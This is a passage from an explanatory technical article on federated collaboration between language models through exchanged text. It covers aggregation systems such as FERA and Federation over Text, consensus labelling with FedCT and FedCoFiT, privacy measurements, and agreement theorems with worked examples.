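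Wang and colleagues prove that both systems converge, meaning that their successive outputs get closer and closer to a fixed result. That result can still be wrong. For example, three parties that settle permanently on the incorrect answer of 20 chickens and 12 rabbits have converged.

Fed-ICL's guarantee concerns the repeated exchange between the parties and the aggregator. Nobody can write down exactly how a large language model's answer depends on its prompt, so a proof about this exchange has to use a simpler description of the model. FERA's proof assumes linear self-attention applied to linear regression. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token affects the next one. The linear version leaves out a step that makes real attention hard to analyse. Given a list of pairs (x, y), linear attention can behave like a procedure that fits a straight line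 to them.

Weighting helps when some parties' estimates are noisier than others. Suppose three parties estimate the slope of the same line, with independent errors that average out to zero. The third party's estimates have a variance of 4, compared with 1 for each of the others. A plain average of the three has a variance of (1 + 1 + 4)/9, or about 0.67. Dropping the third party lowers it to 0.5. Weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 lower it further, to about 0.44, because even a noisy estimate contains some information.

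The improvement depends on errors averaging out to zero. If the third party's estimates hardly vary but are always too high, a rule based on variance will give them most of the weight. One reviewer objected that FERA's proof leaves out biased parties, nonlinear reasoning and the critique step. Wang and colleagues replied that they had wanted to isolate the effect of the weights in a setting simple enough to analyse. The theorem supports trusting noisy parties less in general, but it does not cover the way FERA combines reasoning text.

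The operator also has to decide when to stop. FERA's accuracy kept improving over the rounds in experiments, whereas SEPAL reports that later rounds turned some correct answers into wrong ones. The safest way to choose the number of rounds is to try several on a set of questions with known answers and use the smallest number that gives most of the gain.

### FERA's results and its reviewers

Wang and colleagues tested FERA on GSM8K, AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra problems) and MMLU-Pro. The aggregator used GPT-4o-mini, and the parties used smaller open models, Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave the parties different mixtures of MMLU-Pro subjects and divided the examples in the two mathematics datasets evenly. FERA beat LLM-Debate, GPT-4o-mini on its own, and two methods that train models and combine their weights or adapters. It also needed much less computation than the training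 methods because it runs models without updating them.

During review, Wang and colleagues added a comparison with self-consistency, which samples several solutions from one model and takes the most common answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote as many solutions as FERA produced, but without help from the parties. They ran both methods on five random sets of questions.

| Dataset | Self-consistency | FERA | Difference (points) |
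|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.0% ± 3.9 | 95.1% ± 0.8 | 7.1 |
| AQUA-RAT | 76.9% ± 2.9 | 84.3% ± 4.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.6% ± 2.4 | 63.9% ± 4.1 | 20.3 |

This is a demanding comparison for a system with several models. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues note in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* that such systems often do worse than self-consistency with a single model, even though their answers are more varied. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the five sets, all three of FERA's leads are at least three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

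The cause of FERA's lead is less certain. Self-consistency drew every solution from GPT-4o-mini, whereas FERA also used the parties' models and their examples. Either the models or the examples could account for much of the difference. Matching the number of solutions also doesn't equalise the computation, because FERA's aggregator has to summarise, criticise and combine them. A stricter test would give one central system the same models, examples and total computation.

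All three reviewers raised either the strength of the aggregator's model or the source of the improvement. One suggested using models from the same family throughout, or varying the strength of the aggregator. Wang and colleagues pointed to an experiment in their appendix that used GPT-4o-mini for both the aggregator and the parties. That experiment removes the difference in strength, but it does not show how FERA would work with a weak aggregator. The programme chairs accepted the paper but wrote that the aggregator's contribution was still not completely clear.

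Another reviewer suspected that the parties' labelled examples caused the gains, since they came from the same benchmarks as the questions. Wang and colleagues replied that FERA also beats Fed-GT, a baseline with access to the parties' task-specific information. They argued that Fed-GT should do about as well as FERA if the examples explained all of the gains. The self-consistency comparison could not test this, because it left out the parties and their examples.

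The reviewers also considered the tests too small. The original experiments used 70 questions each for GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, and five per subject for MMLU-Pro. On a set of 70, FERA's lead over self-consistency in mathematics amounts to about five questions. Wang and colleagues re-evaluated FERA with 200 questions and five random draws. Accuracy was 94.3% on GSM8K, 84.7% on AQUA-RAT and 61.4% on MMLU-Pro. These figures are close to the earlier ones, with less variation on AQUA-RAT and MMLU-Pro. This largely answers the concern that FERA's scores depended on a lucky choice of questions. The table above uses the results from the smaller sets.

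The hardest objection to answer concerned the choice of benchmarks. FERA's introduction describes hospitals with private clinical data, but a reviewer pointed out that the models' training had already covered the knowledge in all three datasets. The mathematics examples were also divided evenly, so no party had special expertise to contribute. Wang and colleagues replied that hospitals were only a motivating example and that MMLU-Pro, with its uneven mixture of subjects, was their main test of differing expertise.

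The large gain on MMLU-Pro is consistent with that reply, but the parties there hold extra examples from subjects such as law or chemistry rather than facts that exist nowhere else. A hospital might contribute its own patients' outcomes, which no outside model could know. FERA might do better in that case because the parties would have more to add, or worse because the aggregator could not check their claims against its own knowledge. The experiments do not show which is more likely. They also used small models well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the gains may differ in size with stronger models.

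The reviewers and authors agreed that FERA is data-local but offers no formal privacy guarantee. Questions require as much caution as replies, because if the aggregator belongs to a hospital and asks about a current patient, every party receives that patient's description in the first step.

### Judging parties by their record

An aggregator can judge a party by its past performance instead of relying on the party's own estimate of its uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) adapts a method for weighting human experts. Each model answers calibration questions whose answers the aggregator already knows, and receives a score based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer.

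Because of the logarithm, a confident mistake lowers a model's score much more than a hesitant one. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is 60% sure of the wrong answer scores ln 0.4, or about −0.9, while one that is 99% sure of it scores ln 0.01, or about −4.6. Suppose two models each get nine out of ten questions right. If one always reports 90% confidence and the other always reports 99%, their average scores are −0.33 and −0.47, so the second receives less weight despite being equally accurate.

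This approach would give Party 1 less influence in the earlier vote if it had often been wrong when its uncertainty was low. The study found that methods of combining answers performed similarly when the models were alike, but the weights became important as the models grew more varied and the group contained more unreliable members. Separate organisations are likely to have such a mix of models. They need calibration questions that resemble the real ones, because a model that does well on knee injuries may still be overconfident about rare infections.

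Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PFedMA*, update each party's record during the collaboration itself. Every reply has to list a conclusion, the claims behind it and the evidence for each claim. A judge model scores the reply for suspicious instructions and for weak evidence, and a fixed calculation measures how far its conclusion is from those of the other parties. Higher scores mean greater risk. The total is

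risk = intent + evidence + α × disagreement.

The system keeps α small because a party that disagrees with everyone may be right. The aggregator excludes replies above a set threshold and combines the rest. It also averages each party's past scores and uses the averages to choose whom to ask in the next round. Averaging lets one poor reply count against a party without erasing a good record. For example, a party with four earlier replies and an average evidence score of 0.2 moves to 0.3 after a poor reply that scores 0.7, since (4 × 0.2 + 0.7)/5 = 0.3.

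Li and colleagues report better average performance than Fed-ICL. But the judge still has to recognise weak evidence, which is difficult when the supporting records stay with the party. Another problem is that the update rule, as they state it, applies only to parties whose replies passed the filter. A party whose reply was bad enough to be excluded could therefore look as reliable in the next round as it did before. An operator who adopts the method should record the scores of excluded replies too.

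## Turning exchanged text into lasting guidance or training data

The systems in the previous section exchange text to answer a particular set of questions, but parties can also keep the results for later work. They can collect advice in a shared library that each model reads before it starts a task, or train their models on answers the group has agreed on. A library works with rented models, and a party can delete a bad entry. Training requires weights that the party can change, and errors learned in training are much harder to remove.

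### Building a library of advice

Federation over Text, the system from Yao and colleagues that replaces weight updates with write-ups, starts with an empty library and repeats five steps:

1. Each party's model solves the party's own task with the current library in its prompt.
2. The model reviews its solution, noting which procedures it used, when they apply and why they worked.
3. From this review, it writes a distilled trace, a short set of instructions that could help with similar tasks. The party sends the trace and keeps the task and the full reasoning.
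4. The aggregator's model groups new traces and existing entries that rely on similar skills, looks for connections between them and writes merged entries. One trace can contribute to several entries, so lessons from different fields can combine.
5. The aggregator sends the updated library to every party, and the next round begins.

The loop needs no answer key, because it never checks whether a party solved its task correctly.

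A typical entry names a technique, describes when to use it and lists a few steps. One entry's advice for a model whose web searches keep failing is to stop retrying and go straight to official sites. An agent asked to list five upcoming technology conferences made 79 tool calls without the library, ran out of time and scored 0. With the library from the fifth round, it made 39 calls and scored 0.98. The case is hand-picked, but it shows how general advice can help with a specific job. In the knee example, an entry might contain advice for the insurer's agent to report a missing rule as missing instead of treating it as an exclusion. That advice contains no patient information and would apply to many other claims.

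### Results on PinchBench

The main test used PinchBench, a set of office tasks such as web research, financial analysis and drafting messages. Yao and colleagues gave each of 23 tasks to a separate agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash and built the library over five rounds. They tested it on the same 23 tasks, on PinchBench tasks not used to build it, and on ClawEval, a different benchmark. The figures are averages over three runs.

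| What the agents could read | Existing tasks | Held-out tasks | ClawEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (isolated agents) | 84.1% | 84.7% | 56.5 |
| Pooled traces, unmerged | 87.0% | 76.9% | 69.6 |
| Library merged from each agent's own traces only | 89.9% | 77.4% | 73.7 |
| Full shared library | 94.2% | 92.2% | 74.7 |

On the existing tasks, the full library led isolated agents by about two tasks out of 23. The held-out tasks are a better test of lasting guidance. On those, the library beat pooled traces by 15 points, but pooled traces did worse than sharing no text, so the library's 7.5-point gain over isolated agents is what matters to an operator.

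That gain depends on how the aggregator merges the traces. When it skipped the search for connections between them, the held-out score fell to 83.6%, roughly the isolated level. Length alone doesn't explain why pooling failed. The pooled traces were about 28,000 tokens long and the library about 2,000, but an agent that retrieved at most 4,096 tokens of relevant traces scored only 75.8%.

On ClawEval, by contrast, agents that merged only their own traces scored within about a point of those using the full library, so most of the improvement there came from writing lessons down and very little from exchanging them.

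A library can be useful even when most of the work behind it is wrong. In another experiment, 2,500 agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, each tackled a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. Working alone, the agents got 2.5% right. The library they produced still raised the same model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 53.5% to 69.0%. With pooled traces instead, the model scored 60.1%. A failed attempt can still contain a sound method, such as listing every constraint before calculating, and merging many attempts may filter out some of the errors.

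Merging the PinchBench traces into advice cost about one US cent. Using the library raised the cost of running the held-out tasks from $0.92 to $1.05.

### Recovering the tasks from the traces

A trace leaves out the task description by design. Yao and colleagues tested how much of the task a recipient could recover by giving the PinchBench traces to an attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which tried to reconstruct what each agent had originally received and refined its guesses over three rounds. The reconstructions scored 16.4% on word overlap (F1), compared with 67.8% for reconstructions from full transcripts. The transcripts exposed 26 pieces of personal information, while the traces exposed none. In its closest reconstruction, the attacker recovered file names that showed the task involved a blog post about AI.

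The researchers also searched the shared text for four-token sequences from the original material. They found almost none in the traces and none in the library.

These results support sending distilled traces instead of transcripts, but low word overlap does not rule out a serious leak. A trace that mentions a rare blood disorder might identify a patient even if it shares only a few words with the patient's file. Yao and colleagues write that their tests do not establish a general privacy guarantee, and that traces can reveal a task's topic or structure. They leave formal guarantees to future work.

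### Merging advice without losing what each party needs

An aggregator that condenses several parties' advice can drop a detail that one of them relied on. In *Can Textual Gradient Work in Federated Learning?*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in a system where the parties jointly improve a single prompt. Each party tries the prompt on questions with known answers, and its model criticises the results and revises the prompt. The criticism is called a textual gradient because it guides the revision, much as a gradient in ordinary training shows which way to adjust each weight. The parties send their revised prompts to an aggregator, which either joins them end to end or summarises them.

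On multistep arithmetic, the joined prompts gave an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the summary. The gap was just 0.02 on object counting and grade-school word problems, and telling the summariser to spread information evenly through the text improved results on both. Joined prompts avoid the loss of detail, but they grow with every new party, and each model has to read the whole text with every question. Accuracy also fell as the researchers divided the same data among more parties.

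A different remedy is to give each party its own version. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), parties send proposed edits to a library of skills, which are detailed instructions for using tools and carrying out procedures. The aggregator tracks what each party's model can and cannot do and returns a library adapted to that model. Three identical agents achieved a 45.8% success rate on a benchmark of 20 task families, compared with 37.4% when each agent improved its skills alone. With three different models, the average gain was 5.8 percentage points.

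On five of the task families, personalised libraries beat a single shared one by 9.8 to 12.2 percentage points. That is four or five more tasks out of 41 for each model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Personalisation did not prevent every bad transfer. One model's success on an auditing task fell from 75% to 50% after it received skills that drew on other models' work.

Yao and colleagues instead give every model the same library and let each pick the entries it needs. When they tested FederatedSkill on the held-out PinchBench tasks, it scored 76.1%, below the isolated agents. But FederatedSkill is designed for sequences of closely related tasks, and the held-out set is more varied, so this comparison is inconclusive. Both findings may be right, because a model can easily ignore a short piece of general advice that doesn't apply, whereas detailed tool instructions have to suit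 the model that follows them.

Unlike the previous two systems, *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a new library before releasing it, which requires each party to hold some tasks on which it can measure success. Parties submit small edits to named rules in one shared document, much as programmers submit changes to a shared codebase. Before an edit leaves a party, one model replaces private details with placeholders and another checks the result against a list of the party's private values. The aggregator merges the edits into a candidate version, and every party scores it on its own validation tasks. The candidate replaces the current version only if the combined score is no lower.

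This check would catch many of the harmful merges that pooling lets through. The underlying difficulty, according to the 2026 survey *Federated Agent Optimization*, is that a group without shared concepts or a reliable evaluator finds it harder to tell useful knowledge from noise. Lan and colleagues report results up to 22% better than the strongest alternative and close to those of a system with all the parties' experience in one place. Still, a combined score can rise while one party's falls, so each party should check its own result before adopting an update.

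### Training on labels the parties agree on

Advice takes up space in the prompt every time a model uses it, while training builds the lesson into the weights. *Little is Enough* (Abourayya, Kleesiek and colleagues, 2025) proposes FedCT, a method in which all the parties have the same public set of unlabelled examples. Each party trains a model on its private records, uses it to label the public examples and sends only the labels to an aggregator, which returns the majority label for each example. The parties add these labelled examples to their training data and repeat the process. If three of five models label a film review positive, all five then train on it as a positive review.

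FedCT shares hard labels, such as "positive", instead of probabilities, such as "83% positive". Probabilities give a recipient more information about the model and can therefore reveal more about its training records. In tests on five image datasets with five parties, FedCT's accuracy was within four points of weight averaging on every dataset, and higher on two. Abourayya and colleagues also ran membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty, the attacks scored 0.51–0.53 against hard labels, 0.59–0.63 against probabilities and 0.71–0.76 against shared weights. They caution that such measurements may understate the risk to the most exposed records.

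They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether text was positive or negative. With ten parties, FedCT reached an accuracy of 0.73 on film reviews, against 0.59 for weight averaging, and 0.65 against 0.61 on Twitter posts. The researchers suggest that the consensus is useful early because a pretrained model gives fairly good labels from the start. Guessing would get about half the film reviews right, so weight averaging had barely learned the task, and beating it is weak evidence that FedCT is generally better. The result does show that FedCT can work with a language model.

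Majority voting fails when the parties' data differ too much. In one image experiment, ten parties each had examples of only a few classes, and FedCT's accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.73 for weight averaging. A model trained without examples of coats will label a coat as something else, and such models can outnumber those trained on coats. Requiring 90% agreement instead of a simple majority raised FedCT's accuracy to 0.74. An aggregator serving specialists from different fields should therefore require more than a simple majority before giving all of them an answer to learn from.

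### Finding agreement in free text

Labels are easy to count because they match exactly, but two good answers to "Why does ice float?" will rarely use the same words. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya and colleagues extend the method to free text with a system called FedCoFiT. Each party fine-tunes its model on private data, answers a shared set of public prompts and sends its answers to an aggregator. The aggregator groups answers with similar meanings, using the same kind of sentence encoder that FERA uses to compare examples.

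The encoder's list of numbers for each answer defines an arrow, which the aggregator scales to length 1. The distance between two answers with arrows e and e′ is

distance = 1 − e · e′ = 1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. Real encoders use hundreds of dimensions, but a flat page is enough to show the idea. Suppose five answers point at 10°, 14°, 24°, 80° and 150°. The first two are only 0.002 apart, while those at 14° and 80° are 0.59 apart. The three answers between 10° and 24° form the largest group, and their average direction is about 16°. The aggregator picks the answer nearest to that, the one at 14°, and sends it to all the parties as the answer to train on.

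Both parts of this rule help. With TinyLlama, a very small model, the full rule scored 51.1 on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Picking a random answer from the largest group scored 50.1, and picking the most central of all the answers without grouping them scored 48.2.

The rule finds the most typical answer, so if three of the five parties make the same mistake about ice, all five will train on it. Text from another model can also pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the text, as a later section explains.

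Abourayya and colleagues compared FedCoFiT with three methods that share adapters, using three base models and six training datasets. FedCoFiT had the best score in nine of the 18 combinations, and FLoRA, the strongest adapter method, had the best score in the other nine. Most of the differences between them were under one point, so the results amount to a tie. (On MMLU's four-option questions, every method left TinyLlama below the 25% expected from guessing, so those comparisons carry little weight.)

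The saving in traffic is much clearer. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and ten parties, FedCoFiT transferred about 6 megabytes in total over three rounds, compared with 20.6 gigabytes for FLoRA and 3.1 gigabytes for simple adapter averaging. These measured totals support the earlier calculations for a much larger model.

Surprisingly, FedCoFiT also beat a central model trained on every party's records in 15 of the 18 combinations. The central model's training settings may have been poor, or FedCoFiT's extra training on agreed answers may have helped in ways that a central system could copy. Either way, the result is not good evidence that exchanging text is better than pooling data.

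### What the parties need in common

Methods that train on agreed answers need public examples that resemble the parties' private work. In the main FedCoFiT experiments, the 500 public prompts came from the same dataset as the private records, an unusually good match. Prompts from other instruction collections worked nearly as well, but casual chat prompts lowered TinyLlama's IFEval score from about 51 to 46.9. Cutting the set to 100 prompts or fewer lowered the score to about 48. FedCT's accuracy on one image task fell from 0.77 to 0.65 when the public images came from entirely different categories. A group of clinics, for example, would have to find or write several hundred realistic medical questions that contain no patient details.

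The parties also need models they can train. FedCT places few limits on the type of model and even works with decision trees. FedCoFiT should in principle work across different language models, since the aggregator handles only text. But in each FedCoFiT experiment, all the parties used the same base model and differed at most in the size of their adapters, so this remains untested.

The demands on the aggregator vary widely. In FedCT it only counts labels, and in FedCoFiT it runs an 80-megabyte encoder. Federation over Text needs a model that can find common principles in dozens of write-ups, and how well it does this affects every participant. When Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek a library built by the weaker Gemini model, the held-out score was 87.4%, compared with 92.2% for a library built by DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek still did better with Gemini's library than alone, but using Gemini's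 unmerged traces cut the score to 69.4%.

Finally, the parties' tasks must overlap enough for one party's experience to help another. A library needs less overlap, because advice such as "check the result before reporting it" applies to many kinds of work. Training on agreed answers needs more, since every party has to give sensible answers to the same prompts. Ten insurers that interpret similar rules could use either approach. The clinic, the insurer and the specialist network in the knee example could share advice on how to phrase requests and report missing information, but they have little reason to train on a majority vote about treatment when only one of them has the clinical guidance.

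## When exchanged predictions can equal pooled data

The clinic, the insurer and the specialist in the knee example each know different things about the same case. Voting does not combine such facts, and a library of general advice leaves them out. Economists and computer scientists have studied exchanges in which the parties send each other only their current numerical estimate of the answer and revise it after each message. Sometimes the parties gain everything that pooling their data would give them after a few messages, but in other cases they gain nothing, however long the exchange lasts.

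### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) considered two people who start with the same probabilities (the same prior) and then see different evidence. He proved that if their updated probabilities for an event (their posteriors) are common knowledge, the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

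To prove this, suppose Alice and Bob share a prior, and it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.6. This common knowledge leaves a set of possible situations. Alice's posterior is 0.7 whatever she has seen within that set, so the event's probability over the whole set is 0.7. The same argument for Bob gives 0.6. One prior cannot give the same event two probabilities over the same set, so posteriors that are common knowledge must be equal.

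Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. Alice tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Bob tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. If each knows the other tossed once, each can work out the other's result from the prediction, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how often the other tossed the coin, Bob can't tell how much evidence Alice has, because three heads and one tail would also give 2/3. They may then need several rounds to agree.

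Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) that such an exchange ends in agreement after finitely many steps if each person has finitely many possible observations. The two people may repeat the same conflicting numbers for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that the amount of communication needed for approximate agreement does not depend on how much each person knows. But the number they agree on may be far from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence.

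### The sum and the exclusive-or

An example with two bits shows the difference between agreeing and combining information. Alice and Bob each have one bit, independent of the other's and equally likely to be 0 or 1. They want to predict either the sum of the bits or their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Predictions of the sum (Alice, Bob) | Sum | Predictions of the exclusive-or (Alice, Bob) | Exclusive-or |
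|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

To predict the sum of their two bits, Alice adds her own bit to 0.5, the average value of Bob's. Bob subtracts 0.5 from her prediction to get her bit, then adds his own to get the exact sum. Alice does the same with his prediction. After one exchange, each knows the other's bit and the sum, as they would if they had pooled their data.

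Suppose two models each hold one independent, fair random bit and must predict the exclusive-or of the two. Both predict 0.5 whatever their bits are, so they agree immediately, and further rounds change nothing because their messages never depend on the bits. If they pooled the bits, they would know the answer with certainty. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show that models can agree without having combined their information.

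Reasoning text can solve the exclusive-or problem. If Alice writes "my bit is 1, so the answer is 1 if yours is 0", Bob can finish the calculation. The text works because it discloses her bit. Any other wording that let Bob find the answer would also disclose it, because he can work out her bit from the exclusive-or and his own bit.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that failures like this are rare. With probability 1, the two people reach the same posterior after one step of the procedure as they would by sharing their evidence. The exclusive-or example suggests why. Suppose Bob's bit is 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Alice now predicts 0.51 if her bit is 0 and 0.49 if it is 1, so her prediction reveals her bit and Bob can compute the answer. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, she reports 0.5 either way and he learns nothing. The result therefore gives little assurance to parties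 whose models produce rounded or noisy scores.

Confident agreement can hide the same problem. In a variant from Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner's *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021), Alice and Bob also both see a coin toss. Their bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. Both therefore put the chance that the exclusive-or is 1 at 10% after heads and 90% after tails. They agree from the start and are perfectly calibrated, but the answer they consider more likely is wrong one time in ten. Pooling their data would have prevented these errors, which an operator who checked only agreement and calibration would miss.

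Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement implies accuracy if the parties' information satisfies a strong form of substitutability. Roughly, each party's evidence must be less valuable once the other's is known. The exclusive-or is the opposite case, since each bit is useless alone but determines the answer once the other is known.

### Matching the best linear rule

These older results assume ideal reasoners with a correct shared prior. Collina and three colleagues showed in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) that parties can agree under weaker conditions that an algorithm can meet. *Collaborative Prediction* later added a guarantee about accuracy.

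In its model, Alice and Bob have different recorded facts, called features, about the same case. For example, Alice might have a patient's scans and Bob the physician's notes. For K rounds, they take turns predicting an outcome between 0 and 1, and they send each other only their predictions. In the main version of the protocol, both then learn the true outcome and move on to the next case.

Collina and colleagues compare the final predictions with those of the best linear rule that uses all the parties' features. A linear rule multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and here the size of the weights is limited. They prove that, under two conditions, the parties' average squared error exceeds the rule's by at most an amount that shrinks as the exchange and the number of cases grow. The parties may also do better than the rule.

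One condition is that, across all the cases in which Bob said 0.3 and Alice replied 0.6, no linear rule using Alice's own features should beat simply predicting 0.6. The same must hold for every other pair of predictions, in every round, and for Bob as well. Collina and colleagues call this having no "conversation swap regret" and give an algorithm that achieves it approximately.

The other condition, weak learning, requires that whenever a joint rule beats a constant guess on some set of cases, a rule using one party's features alone also beats it, if only slightly. Bounded linear rules always satisfy this condition. Rules that include the exclusive-or do not, because neither bit alone helps predict the outcome. The theorem still holds for the exclusive-or, but its guarantee is not useful there because the best linear rule always predicts 0.5.

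Even for linear rules, one prediction from each party may not be enough, as in this simplified version of a counterexample from Collina and colleagues. A patient's true test result is 0 or 1, and a faulty machine adds 1 to half of the readings at random. Bob has the reading, and Alice has the fault log. The true result is the reading minus the fault, which is a linear rule.

Alice's log contains no information about the patient, so she predicts 0.5. Bob predicts 0 for a reading of 0, 1 for a reading of 2, and 0.5 for a reading of 1. When the reading is 1, both predict 0.5, and no formula applied to those two numbers can recover the result. But if Alice speaks again, she can infer from Bob's 0.5 that his reading was 1, subtract the fault, and send the exact answer.

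### Why the exchange works

The proof for linear rules has five steps:

1. A justified change lowers the error. Suppose Alice says 0.3 on some group of cases and Bob replies 0.5. If the outcomes in that group average 0.5, his reply lowers the mean squared error by (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04.
2. The error cannot fall forever, so large changes must become rare. In at least one round, the share of cases in which the reply differs from the previous prediction by ε or more is at most 1/(2Kε²), plus terms that shrink as cases accumulate. With 500 rounds and ε = 0.1, this share is 10%.
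3. In that round, the two parties' predictions are nearly the same. Alice cannot improve hers much with her features, and Bob cannot improve his much with his. The nearly shared prediction therefore leaves little room for improvement by either party alone.
4. A joint linear rule is the sum of a rule on Alice's features and a rule on Bob's. If the sum could predict the remaining errors, at least one of the two parts would have to predict some of them, and that party could have improved its prediction. So the joint rule cannot do much better either.
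5. Later rounds cannot raise the error by much, so the final predictions keep the guarantee.

The fourth step explains why the exchange can be slow. If the joint rule lowers the squared error by γ, the proof guarantees that one party's own rule lowers it by at least γ²/(16C²), where C limits the size of each party's contribution. With C = 0.5, a joint reduction of 0.2 guarantees a reduction of only 0.01 from one party's own rule. Collina and colleagues show that this squared relationship is the best possible for linear rules.

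### How many rounds the guarantee needs

The number of rounds depends on what the parties know at the start. The bounds below are for linear rules, and the first and last leave out constant factors.

| Setting | Length of the exchange | Limit on the extra error |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoners with a correct shared prior | K rounds per case | C × K^(−1/6) |
| Training on past cases with known outcomes | At most m² rounds, with predictions rounded to multiples of 1/m | 8C × √(3/m) on the training cases |
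| T new cases in any order, each outcome revealed afterwards | About T^(3/28) rounds per case | About T^(−1/56) per case |

These guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so a limit above 0.25 is useless. With C = 0.5, the limit for past cases drops below 0.25 only when m exceeds 768, and the exchange can then take up to about 590,000 rounds. The parties would also have to repeat the whole exchange for each new patient. For a million new cases in any order, T^(−1/56) is still 0.78. Halving the limit for ideal reasoners takes 64 times as many rounds.

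These are all worst-case limits, and real exchanges may finish far sooner, as the fault log example does. The theorem proves that predictions alone can be enough for a broad class of problems, but it gives no reason to expect that three or four rounds will be enough. An operator can find that out only by testing real cases.

### Longer chains of parties

With more than two parties, the order of messages matters. Kearns, Roth and Ryu's *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) describes a network in which each agent sees some features and its predecessors' predictions, fits a linear rule to them and passes on only its own prediction. In the fault log example, a chain from Bob to Alice ends with the exact answer, but a chain from Alice to Bob does not, because Alice's log looks useless on its own and her prediction leaves it out.

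Going round the chain repeatedly can repair such losses. Suppose every M consecutive agents together see all the features. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*, prove that in the worst case the extra error can stay above a fixed level until the chain has M² agents, and then falls in proportion to M²/D, where D is the chain's length. For ten parties with one feature each, M² is 100, or ten trips round the group. The fixed level in their proof is only about 0.00008, so the result is more informative about how the error scales than about how large it will be. For any fixed set of probabilities, the error eventually falls much faster.

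A better layout lets each agent read two earlier predictions. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) proves that a suitable network of this kind always matches the best linear rule exactly, using on the order of d² agents for d features. If each agent sees one feature and reads only one prediction, no finite chain guarantees an exact match for every problem with three or more features.

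### Usefulness and disclosure

Alice's message can bring her private record to bear on Bob's prediction only if it tells him something about that record. Information theory makes this precise. Let A be Alice's record, B Bob's record, M her message and Y the outcome, and let I stand for the average reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. If the message depends on the outcome only through Alice's record, then

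I(Y; M | B) ≤ I(A; M | B).

The left side is how much Bob learns about the outcome, and the right side is how much he learns about Alice's record. In the sum example, both sides are one bit. In the exclusive-or example, both sides are zero bits when Alice sends her prediction and one bit when she states her bit. The limit applies to any message, including a summary or a full reasoning trace.

The inequality runs in only one direction, so a message that includes a patient's name may disclose a great deal without improving accuracy. The parties can therefore reduce disclosure without losing accuracy, but only by removing what the task doesn't need. In both bit examples, each party can always work out the other's bit from the exact answer and its own bit, so that disclosure is part of the task and does not count as leakage here. A recipient with neither bit learns nothing about either individual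 bit from the exclusive-or alone, but it can infer both from a sum of 0 or 2.

The inequality also leaves out help that does not depend on private records. For example, a stronger model's reasoning on a public mathematics problem can help a weaker model working on the same problem. This help comes from the stronger model's skill, so it need not disclose anyone's data.

Sending only numbers limits disclosure, though less than it may seem. Five whole percentages from 0 to 100 have about 10.5 billion possible combinations, more than the number of people alive. Honest predictions would normally carry far less information than that, but restricting messages to predictions does not guarantee privacy. How much real messages reveal has to be measured.

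### What language models would have to do

Developers do not train language models to meet the theorem's condition on predictions, and ordinary calibration does not guarantee it. Suppose a model replies 0.6 whether its partner says 0.3 or 0.9, and the two cases are equally common. If the outcome occurs 40% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, the model is perfectly calibrated overall even though its replies don't depend on its partner's predictions. A party would have to check calibration separately for each range of partner messages and each round.

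In the proof, the parties converge because each change makes the predictions more accurate. Language models can also converge by merely deferring to one another, a tendency Du and colleagues noticed in their debaters, and this need not improve accuracy.

The theorem also assumes truthful reports. If Alice's bit is 0 but she predicts a sum of 1.5, Bob's answer will be too high by one, and he can't detect the error until he sees the true sum. Aumann noted that announced posteriors become common knowledge only if the two people trust each other. Collina and colleagues assume honest participation and leave protocols that resist manipulation to future work. They also give a version in which parties send recommended actions instead of probabilities, much as the specialist network does, but both parties must judge those actions by the same measure of benefit. An insurer that saves money by refusing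 treatment may judge them differently from the clinic.

Parties could meet the calibration condition more easily by leaving the predictions to ordinary statistical models and using language models only to turn notes into features. This would require many matched cases with known outcomes, because the algorithm for new cases trains a separate predictor for each round and each range of partner predictions. With ten rounds and ten ranges, the two parties would need 91 predictors between them, each trained on a fraction of the cases.

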